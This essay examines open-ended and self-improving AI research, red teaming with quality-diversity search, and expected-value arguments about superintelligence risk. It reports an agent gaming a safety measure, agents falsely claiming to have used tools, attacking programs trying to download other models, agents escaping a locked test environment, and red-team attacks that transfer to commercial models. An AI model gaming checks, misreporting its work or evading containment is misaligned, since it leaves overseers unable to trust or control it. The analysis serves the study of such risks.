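With L at 5.7 billion years and D at 1.5 billion, n is about 2.7, so Watson suggests two or three hard steps. The most likely are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cells that make up animals and plants, and the human combination of abilities.

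Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Supporters of the model point out that each proposed step happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that other attempts may have died out without leaving a trace, or that the first success may have blocked later ones by taking all the space and food. Humans, for example, may have driven their closest rivals to extinction.

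They argue that humans appeared late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history.

Watson replies that a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so slow environmental change does not fully explain why one arose so recently. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their account removes one reason to think intelligence is rare, but gives little direct evidence that it is common.

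Telescopes may help to decide between two predictions. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find one that life produced. Finding oxygen and methane in the same atmosphere would be much stronger evidence of life than finding oxygen alone, which can also form without life.

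Artificial evolution can be more useful for studying the later steps, such as the one from simple nervous systems to general intelligence, than the chemistry of early oceans. In Avida, the logic function EQU evolved in nearly half the populations in one environment and in none in another, so the difficulty of an evolutionary step depends partly on the environment.

### Starting from human data

Starting from scratch has always been a matter of degree. A person wrote the ancestral program in Avida, and Clune accepted that researchers might have to supply some of an AI-GA's raw materials, such as the types of neuron. But Avida's ancestor could not perform any logic operations, whereas the foundation model in the Darwin Gödel Machine had already learned to program from human writing.

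This difference undermines most of what Clune hoped to learn. If such a system reached general intelligence, the sufficient conditions would include a vast amount of text written by beings who were already intelligent. Researchers could use its success rate to estimate how often capable systems improve, but not how often intelligence appears where there was none. They would also learn little about human origins from its route, because human ancestors had no such text to learn from.

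Researchers can still use systems built on foundation models to learn how inventions accumulate once intelligence exists. Lenski and colleagues, whose organisms reproduced asexually, suggested that sex might speed up the evolution of complex features by combining functions that had evolved in different lineages. Weng and colleagues' group-evolving agents are a rough parallel. They borrow tools from one another, and they did better than agents in separate branches.

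Researchers could also apply Avida's methods to these systems. To learn whether the Darwin Gödel Machine needed its low-scoring ancestors, they could undo the changes those ancestors introduced and see whether the winning agent got worse. They could repeat the whole run many times to measure the role of chance. Zhang and colleagues' run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, so fifty would cost $1.1 million, which may be why they reported only one.

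Researchers could also keep the foundation model outside the evolving world and use it to search thousands of runs for interesting ones, while the organisms still started from simple rules. As long as the model's choices did not affect which organisms survived, the results would be evidence of what can evolve from simple beginnings. But the companies that now employ the leading advocates have little commercial reason to pay for such experiments, because a system that starts with human knowledge becomes useful much sooner.

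## Do open-ended methods help make AI safer?

Open-ended search is good at finding weaknesses in finished AI models, and researchers have used the results to repair some of them. The main new danger of self-improving AI is a system that keeps changing itself, and there is very little evidence that open-ended search helps people control such a system.

Clune says safety is one of his reasons for doing this work. He writes that open-ended methods find surprising abilities and failures in leading models, and can help developers "automatically patch them". He cites three projects by people now at Recursive. Rocktäschel co-wrote Rainbow Teaming, and Clune co-wrote Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play.

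### Finding faults in finished models

Before releasing a model, developers usually have testers try to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a search for the most harmful answer can keep returning to one kind of attack. Testers want to find many different weaknesses, because fixing one may leave the others open. Quality-diversity search therefore suits red teaming better than it suits packing circles, where only the best answer counts.

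In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) searched for requests that make a chatbot give unsafe answers. They stored the requests in a grid of ten kinds of risk by ten styles of request. In each round, a language model rewrote a stored request to fit a different square, and the chatbot answered it. A judge model then compared this answer with the chatbot's answer to the request already in that square, and the request that produced the more unsafe answer was kept.

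After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored requests drew unsafe answers from two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% did so from two other open models. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe, and its judgments matched people's 81% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (83%). All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models.

The variety seems to have helped. Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of 100 listed harmful behaviours, while an established attack method using the same model to write its requests elicited 11. A different classifier counted only 7 and 1, so the size of Rainbow Teaming's lead depended heavily on what counted as harmful.

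People chose the grid's categories, so the search could not reveal a kind of risk nobody had thought of. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) tried to find such surprises by having one model invent tests for another. The inventing model looks at some earlier tests, writes a new one with a way to score it, and discards it if it is too similar to the others. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of test at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but got three simple arithmetic steps in a row wrong.

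Human raters judged 92.2% of the tests clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores. The scores were less reliable on very difficult tests, where new and possibly dangerous abilities may show up first. The automatic scorer also passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, so it would miss some failures.

The search was also far from complete. About a fifth of the proposed tests were still new after 5,000 rounds, and when a Claude model invented the tests, it produced 2,873, many of them stranger than GPT-4o's. A tester can't tell from such a list how many weaknesses remain.

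In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes competing programs. In the paper's safety game, an attacking program tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and a defending program tries to stop it. Attackers from the quality-diversity version of the method beat six of seven ready-made defences, but never the seventh, which combined several of the earlier ones.

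Feedback on how the programs performed mattered more than the archive. A version without that feedback reliably beat only the two weakest defences. A version with no archive, which kept only its current attacker, beat the same six defences as the quality-diversity version, though it beat three of them less often.

### Repairing the faults

Automated Capability Discovery repaired nothing. Lu and colleagues recommend it as an addition to existing safety tests and not a replacement for them.

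Samvelyan and colleagues did repair a model, a small version of Llama. They ran their search against it 15 times and collected 1,500 requests. They trained the model to refuse the requests from 12 of the runs and kept those from the other three for testing. The model's general ability barely changed. Its score on a set of maths problems fell from 22.4% to 21.9%.

| Attack on the Llama model | Success before training | Success after training |
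|---|---|---|
| Unseen requests from the original searches | 92% | 0.3% |
| A different automated attack method | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

The 0.3% figure overstates how well the repair worked. The unseen requests came from searches against the old model, so they probably resembled the ones in the training data. A determined attacker would look for whatever still worked on the repaired model, as the new search did. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to make the model more robust, but they did not run any.

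In the password game, Dharna and colleagues had the language model write new defences and tested them against 18 successful attackers. Within ten attempts, the model produced defences that stopped all 18 and still let the chatbot answer harmless questions. The version without feedback did the same, so writing these defences did not depend on open-ended search.

The new defences were also tested only against those 18 attackers, not against a new search for ways around them. The Llama results show how much difference a new search can make. The defences were instructions and code around the chatbot, so anyone who ran the underlying model without them would find the same weaknesses.

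Clune's claim about automatic patching therefore has some support from a partial repair of one small model and a simple game. Dharna and colleagues think such a system would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them. That is plausible when the program can easily check whether the password leaked, but much less certain for harms that are hard to define or take months to appear.

The same methods can help attackers. Rainbow Teaming's requests were on average half as successful against other models as against their intended target, and one set worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time. An attacker could therefore search for weaknesses in a freely available model and use them against a commercial one. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit the weaknesses they find without reporting them.

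Finding faults in AI models is meant to make them safer, but it can also speed up their development. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could train on the tests they invent, which might help them improve themselves.

### Use in real safety testing

The clearest example of automated testing before a release is only loosely related to open-ended search. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that researchers used AI agents to look for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it. It also describes Petri, a tool in which researchers supply a suspicion and one model tests it by inventing scenarios and questioning another model. Such tools use models to test models, but people still decide what to look for.

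*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes how researchers built on Petri to reproduce the kinds of misbehaviour seen in a real incident. They did this after the incident, which is easier than predicting misbehaviour that no one has seen yet.

Research closer to Rainbow Teaming has continued. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to map where a model fails, and is intended for checks before release. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of finding varied toxic answers and warns against reducing variety to a single score. One method found requests that were more spread out overall, while the other found more distinct local groups. Without a single score, it is hard for a developer to decide when a search has covered enough. These are research experiments and don't show that companies depend on such searches to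 decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Does managing superintelligence require open-ended discovery?

Hughes and colleagues make a broader argument than Clune. They say open-ended discovery is essential for people to manage the risks of superintelligence, just as societies keep developing norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

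1. A superintelligence will keep producing things that people cannot predict.
2. Some of these will cause problems that nobody has prepared for.
3. A fixed set of safeguards will therefore fail sooner or later.
4. People need safeguards that keep finding solutions to new problems and get stronger with each one.

This is a good argument against testing a system once and then trusting it. But it leaves open who should find the solutions. People developed the norms and institutions in the comparison, and human researchers could keep improving safeguards with the help of narrow tools. Rainbow Teaming can keep searching for new weaknesses without acting in the outside world or rewriting itself.

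Hughes and colleagues could reply that narrow systems are too limited. They point out that a system like AlphaGo cannot combine insights from different fields, and a superintelligence might cause problems that can't be solved without doing so. But a defender with such broad abilities would itself be a powerful open-ended system, and people would first need a way to control it.

The argument also concerns what people would need if superintelligence existed, which is not a reason to create it. Clune's reason is his belief that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway. Someone who rejects that belief can accept all four steps of the argument and still oppose building superintelligence.

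Hughes and colleagues say people must be able to steer an open-ended system and understand what it creates well enough to oversee it. They describe directing such a system towards any goal while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem. They also say nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that still has these problems. Their paper therefore supports narrow uses now and research into control, but building general systems only if that research succeeds.

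### Controlling a system that keeps changing

All three of Clune's projects looked for faults in models that stayed the same during the search. If a system keeps rewriting or retraining itself, developers have to repeat the tests throughout the run, as Sheth and colleagues propose.

An invented example shows how good the tests would have to be. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and the tests catch 90% of such faults. One change in 1,000 then introduces a fault that the tests miss. After n changes, the chance of having missed at least one is

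1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is about 8% after 80 changes, the length of a Darwin Gödel Machine run, and 63% after 1,000. If the tests caught 99% of the faults, the chance after 1,000 changes would fall to just under 10%. Better fault-finding could therefore help a lot with self-improving systems too, but only if the tests stayed that good as the system became more capable and harder to understand.

In experiments so far, systems that change themselves have tended to become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and that the decline grew as training continued. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes similar declines when agents change their memory, tools or ways of working. One agent that operates a computer completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it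 changed itself and 55.3% afterwards.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier research compared agents before and after such changes without ruling out chance or other causes of the failures. This is a reasonable doubt about how large the effect is, but a decline in every model tested is harder to explain by chance than a decline in one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest making safety part of what the system tries to improve. They tried something similar with the Darwin Gödel Machine, asking it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The top-scoring agent gamed the measure without solving the problem, while the runner-up made real but partial progress.

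Self-improvement can make a system safer, but the system may instead learn to pass a safety test without becoming safer. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping one part of the system unchangeable, so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. This would help only if the rest of the system could not deceive or bypass that part.

Developers can also isolate a system while it runs. In the password game, some attacking programs tried to download other AI models to help them, and the isolated environment blocked the downloads. That is encouraging, but those programs were weak compared with the OpenAI agents that escaped from a locked test environment in 2026. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their own experiments were never unsafe, but say scaled-up versions could be.

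In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that they could offer "few confident recommendations" for keeping open-ended search safe. Their main worry was that a designer influences the results only indirectly. Someone who trains an ordinary classifier can reward accuracy, but the designer of an open-ended search sets incentives for a whole system and hopes that it produces something useful. They compared this role to regulating an economy.

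The evidence from biology is mixed. People can sometimes reshape what evolution has made, as breeders did when they produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads badly damaged wildlife and had no effect on the pest. Retraining a finished model is more like breeding foxes, because people can inspect each result before deciding what to do next. They have less opportunity to do that with a system that keeps changing itself, and the 2026 survey still treats whether such a system can stay safe without human input as an open question.

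## How the advocates weighed benefits against risks

Clune concluded in both 2019 and 2026 that the benefits of this work outweigh the risks. He did not give numbers for both sides either time, and he compared different things. In 2019 he weighed getting general AI sooner against the extra danger of getting it from an AI-GA. In 2026 he weighed everything that superintelligence might bring against everything that might go wrong. The difference matters because a risk that seems small compared with the benefit of curing all diseases can seem large compared with the benefit of curing them a year earlier.

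### Clune's reasoning in 2019

In the 2019 paper, Clune considers only the risks that the AI-GA path adds, and leaves aside whether anyone should build general AI at all. He says this path is more dangerous than the manual path, for three reasons.

The AI-GA path could succeed suddenly. A program might achieve little until somebody adds the last missing component, then improve rapidly without more computing power. Clune thought this unlikely soon and expected warning signs, but he could imagine a scientist starting an experiment, going to bed and waking up to find that it had created sentient life.

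Designers would also have less control over the AI's values. If they copied the ruthless competition of natural selection, they might get an AI with human vices such as violence and deception. Some people might copy it anyway if they thought that would be faster. An AI-GA would probably produce a machine that nobody understands. Clune conceded that large hand-built networks might be almost as hard to understand, so this difference could be small.

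He then explains why he published the idea anyway:

- Technology has on balance done more good than harm, although this technology could be an exception.
- Society can prepare better if it knows about the AI-GA path and its dangers.
- If this is the fastest path to general AI, somebody will probably take it. Clune struggled to think of a powerful technology that people could have invented and didn't.

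The good record of past technology is weak evidence here, because few past inventions could have killed everyone, and if one had, nobody would have survived to record it. Human cloning is one possible exception to the claim about inventions, since scientists have cloned monkeys but nobody is known to have cloned a person. But cloning people offers little profit or military advantage, so the example is weak evidence that companies and governments would hold back from AI. The argument about preparing society supports publishing the idea more than it supports building the technology. Clune says very intelligent people disagreed with him even about publishing.

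Clune also writes that even someone who gives AI-GAs only a 1% to 5% chance of producing general AI first should want a corresponding share of research money to go to them. He himself thought AI-GAs were more likely than not to get there first. He adds that the argument works only if one concludes that the benefits of getting general AI faster outweigh the risks of getting it this way, "which I ultimately do".

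That condition carries the whole argument. Let p be the chance that AI-GAs get there first, B the benefit of the time saved and R the expected harm from the extra danger. The expected gain is roughly

p × (B − R).

A small p makes the gain smaller, but if R is larger than B, the result is a loss whatever the value of p. So the 1% to 5% figure can help decide how much to invest only after somebody has shown that B is larger than R. Clune gives no value for either.

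Clune gives the other probability in an analogy. He writes that if there were a 1% chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid hitting Earth within ten or a hundred years, people would be foolish not to discuss how to track and stop it. He uses the analogy to defend discussing dangers that many of his colleagues considered fantastical. It can't show whether a 1% risk from AI is acceptable, because an asteroid has no benefits to weigh against the danger.

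A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, were less sure whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. They imagined two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they make fast progress but may also discover worse weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share, and progress nearly stops. They left open how to get the most benefit for the least risk, because the same freedom leads to both good and bad discoveries.

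### Suffering in the simulation

Clune points out that evolution produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of animal suffering, and that an AI-GA that imitated evolution might create simulated creatures that suffer too. The usual debate about AI risk leaves out this possible harm.

Clune uses a thought experiment to argue that artificial agents could feel pain. If a computer simulated a whole human brain and body, down to each subatomic particle, he thinks the simulated person would probably feel what the real one feels. If so, there is no good reason to assume that sufficiently complex artificial agents could never feel pain. Some philosophers disagree, and a perfect copy of a brain is very different from the simple agents in today's experiments.

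The expected suffering could still be large. If a run creates ten billion agents that each live for one simulated day in distress, and there is a 1% chance that such agents can feel anything, the expected suffering is 100 million days, or about 270,000 years. That total would grow if researchers repeated the run many times to learn how likely intelligence is to arise, as Clune hoped they would.

Clune asks whether society should ban algorithms that cause suffering in virtual agents, and how to balance that suffering against the benefits of general AI for people and the planet. He doesn't answer either question. The paper's conclusion lists untold suffering among the downsides, but he doesn't explain how much weight he gave it in his verdict. The 2026 essay doesn't mention suffering in virtual agents.

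### Safety as a condition

Hughes and colleagues make safety a requirement instead of weighing benefits against risks. They call solutions to the main safety problems "minimum specifications" for any system worth building. One of these problems is how people can understand and steer an open-ended system.

Someone who only weighs benefits against risks could accept a seriously dangerous system if its benefits were large enough. An engineer who treats safety as a requirement would reject that system, just as an inspector would fail a bridge that can't hold its own weight, however many people want to use it.

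Hughes and colleagues also think that safety and usefulness mostly go together. If people can no longer understand a system's inventions, they can neither oversee it nor learn from it, and by the 2024 definition a system they can't learn from is no longer open-ended for them. This makes the trade-off look smaller than it does to Sheth and colleagues, who expect safety to reduce speed or novelty.

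It is hard to decide when a system has met the specification. Nobody can make the danger exactly zero, so somebody has to choose an acceptable level, and Hughes and colleagues don't propose one. Choosing it requires weighing the benefits against the risks, which the requirement seemed to avoid. A 0.1% chance of extinction might seem safe to someone who expects a cure for ageing but reckless to someone who expects better advertising.

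Zhang and colleagues use a similar condition. They write in their abstract that automating AI development would bring its benefits much sooner "if done safely", and they repeat the point in their conclusion. Even people who want to ban the research could agree with that, because it leaves open how likely developers are to do it safely.

Their ethics statement claims only that the benefits of this experiment outweigh its risks. The benefits it names are better methods for controlled self-improvement and a demonstration of practical safeguards. The main risks are misuse of a stronger coding agent and unsafe behaviour introduced by self-modification. The experiment ran in isolated environments with time limits and a full record of changes. A reader could accept that claim and still doubt that a far more powerful version would be worth running.

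### The verdict of 2026

In the 2026 essay, Clune drops the condition and writes that the potential benefits of superintelligence are tremendous "and that they outweigh the risks". He expects disruption along the way but thinks the technology will probably be massively beneficial overall. He says he has thought about the question for more than ten years and lost sleep over it, and he has advised governments on the risks.

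His last paragraph makes a weaker claim, that the benefits "are more likely to outweigh the risks". This would not be enough by itself, because a bet can be likely to go well and still be a bad one. Someone with a 90% chance of winning $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing a house should not play. To know whether superintelligence is a good bet, one needs to know how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the benefits.

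Clune gives neither. Nobody has reliable figures, so it would be unfair to demand precise ones, but even a rough range would let readers see whether they disagree with him about the danger, the benefits, or how much danger is acceptable.

### A different comparison

An invented example shows why the change between 2019 and 2026 matters. Suppose engineers on the manual path would produce superintelligence in 15 years, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone, while AI-GAs would produce it in 12 years, with an 8% chance.

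Compared with having no superintelligence at all, the AI-GA offers a 92% chance of curing all diseases. Many people would accept the risk for that, and Clune's 2026 verdict uses this comparison. In 2019, Clune compared the AI-GA with the manual path. On that comparison the AI-GA is much harder to justify, because it brings the same cures only three years sooner and adds an extra 3% chance that everyone dies.

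The 2019 comparison is right whenever people could get superintelligence another way, while the 2026 comparison is appropriate only if the alternative is never building it.

Clune believes that self-improving AI is inevitable, so he can't weigh his work against a world without it. If he is right, most of the cures and most of the danger will come whether or not he contributes, so he can't count those cures as a benefit of his work or be blamed for all of the danger. He can only weigh how his work affects when superintelligence arrives and how safe it is.

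One could read the essay as addressing the argument from benefits to readers who think people can still choose, and the argument from inevitability to those who think they can't. But the first group will want to know why they should not choose a slower or safer route, and answering them again requires comparing the routes on timing and safety.

Clune hopes to make self-improving AI safer. A company like Recursive could do that and also help it arrive sooner. Both would be good, but the company could also push its rivals to hurry and take less care. The value of the work therefore depends on how much extra risk is worth accepting to get self-improving AI a year sooner.

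### The break-even risk

The simplest way to answer is to count lives. Let D be the number of people who die each year, f the share of those deaths that superintelligence would prevent, t the number of years by which it arrives sooner, and N the number of people alive. The gain is f × D × t lives. If the faster route adds a probability r that everyone dies, the expected loss is r × N lives. The two are equal when

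r = f × D × t / N.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year. Taking 60 million deaths, 8.2 billion people and half of deaths preventable, one year's gain gives

r = 0.5 × 60 million × 1 / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37%.

So bringing superintelligence forward by a year saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it adds less than about a 1 in 270 chance of extinction. In the invented example, a gain of three years would justify an added risk of up to 1.1%. The AI-GA added 3%, so it would be a bad choice on this measure, even though it had a 92% chance of going well.

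By the same formula, safety work that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation, as many as bringing superintelligence forward by 2.7 years. If Clune's work makes superintelligence even slightly safer, that could matter more than any time he saves, but a slight increase in danger could easily cancel the gain.

### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 0.37% depends on what superintelligence can do, who gets the benefits and whose lives count.

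| Change to the assumptions | Break-even risk for one year's gain |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.37% |
| It prevents all deaths | 0.73% |
| Cures reach only a fifth of the people they could save | 0.07% |
| A person saved gains 10 years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.09% |
| The lives of 100 billion future people also count | 0.03% |

The row on future people assumes that extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives. Those people would gain almost nothing from a cure that arrived a year earlier, long before their birth, but they would never be born if humanity died out. With ten trillion future people, the break-even risk falls to about 0.0003%. People who give future generations full weight should therefore accept very little extra risk of extinction to get a cure sooner.

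One exception is that superintelligence might protect humanity from other threats, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. If those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove it, then getting superintelligence a year sooner would justify accepting up to 0.1% more risk of extinction from AI. This holds however many future people are counted, because extinction by war would prevent their existence just as extinction by AI would.

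Counting years of life instead of deaths usually lowers the break-even risk, since many of those who die each year are old, and a cure for one disease may give them only a few more years. A treatment that reversed ageing might instead give each person it saved centuries. But everyone else would also expect to live for centuries once the treatment arrived, so extinction would take far more years from them too. The two effects nearly cancel, and the break-even risk returns to about 0.37%.

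Waiting can also make superintelligence safer. On the original assumptions, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. Suppose the risk today is 10% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year lowers the risk by one point, the tenth by 0.39 points and the eleventh by only 0.35, so the best delay is ten years, which reduces the risk to about 3.5%.

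If research removed only 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year would lower it by just 0.2 percentage points, and waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. The dispute over pacing is therefore largely about how quickly researchers can make AI safer. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a delay of that length would prevent far more deaths than it caused.

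### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have studied the related question of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for wealth and longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examines it with two simple models.

In the first, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth. In the United States that is about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should keep using the AI until

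v = g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g / δ is 10, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, it loses value slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5, which is less than 6, so they should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both yearly risk figures "completely made up".

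In the second model, there is a single risk at the start, and society must either accept it or give up the AI permanently. The model also takes better medicine into account. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
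| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better wealth can make a life. Halving the death rate justifies a far larger risk, because the gain is in years of life, as is the loss from extinction, so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer.

This helps Clune's case in one way. The cures he promised in 2026 justify much more risk than the abundance does. If superintelligence made everyone rich but medical progress stayed slow, as the evidence from drug trials suggests it might for a while, the acceptable risk would be only a few per cent.

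But Jones compares using AI with never using it, which is why his break-even figures are near 30%, while the break-even risk for one year's gain is 0.37%. Someone who believes self-improving AI is inevitable therefore can't use his figures to defend building it sooner.

In his model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer as well. This result also disappears if the same medicine would arrive a little later by another route.

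Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. Houlden (2024) added both in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error had kept the code from finding the best pause in some cases. The corrected version showed that a pause was worthwhile in some of those cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, now argues that people should accept more risk than many think they should. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, since everyone alive today will die without a major advance in medicine.

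He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

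Bostrom's 97% figure doesn't make a risk that high acceptable when people can lower it by waiting, and he goes on to ask how long they should wait. In most of his examples, they should wait a few years at most. Waiting is worth least when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

In many cases he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully using it. Researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to test. Some of the safety gains would come in the first weeks or months, and progress would slow after about a year.

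His model probably overstates the short-run case for launching quickly. He assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die annually. The real figure is about 0.76%, because most deaths come late in life. In the earlier example of a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, if superintelligence could prevent all deaths, it would be best to launch at once with a 2.5% death rate, but to wait three or four years at the real rate. The gap narrows over longer delays, because the people alive now grow older and more of them die each year.

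Bostrom also counts only people already alive, and leaves future generations for later work. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would cite it to argue for speed anyway, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. A defender replied that it is worth working out what one moral view implies, even if the best view combines several.

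The plan to pause just before launch works only if people notice that the system is ready. Clune feared in 2019 that the first scientist to create a working AI-GA might not know it until afterwards. If an AI-GA took off without warning, there might be no time to test the finished system safely, and Bostrom's fast development would lose much of its justification.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. A temporary pause could become permanent, and the benefits would never come. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but some also apply to any attempt to control AI, including the safeguards that Clune supports.

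### Who bears the risk, and who decides

A surgical patient takes the risk, gets the benefit and signs the consent form. With superintelligence, these can be different people.

If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, a purely selfish person should choose to get it a year sooner as long as the added risk is no greater than their own chance of dying in that year. That chance is about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and roughly 5% for an 80-year-old. No single launch date would suit both, although many old people would also consider their grandchildren, and many young people their parents.

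Jones and Bostrom both expect poorer people to accept more risk, since they have more to gain. That holds only if the benefits reach them, which may take much longer than in rich countries. Future generations, who can't be consulted, face the largest loss.

Age doesn't determine people's views, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

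Bostrom notes that developers might gain unusual profits and glory from a successful launch, while the danger falls on everybody. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors should take larger risks than would be best for humanity, even if they value their own survival. Better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner, and so would not always reduce the overall risk.

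A mistaken launch also becomes more likely as more developers decide independently. Suppose launching a system would be a mistake, and each of ten companies has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. The chance that at least one of them launches it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic company decides for everyone, even if all ten are careful and well-meaning. A developer who finds that most informed people disagree with its favourable estimate should therefore trust that estimate less.

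In 2019 Clune gave his own view but said that a main goal was to get others to discuss the question, and he addressed his proposals to society and the research community. In his 2026 essay, by contrast, he describes a conclusion he reached personally. He doesn't say there what evidence would change his mind, or name anyone outside Recursive who could tell the company to stop. Unless governments step in, the people who would bear nearly all the risk have no say in whether Recursive takes it.
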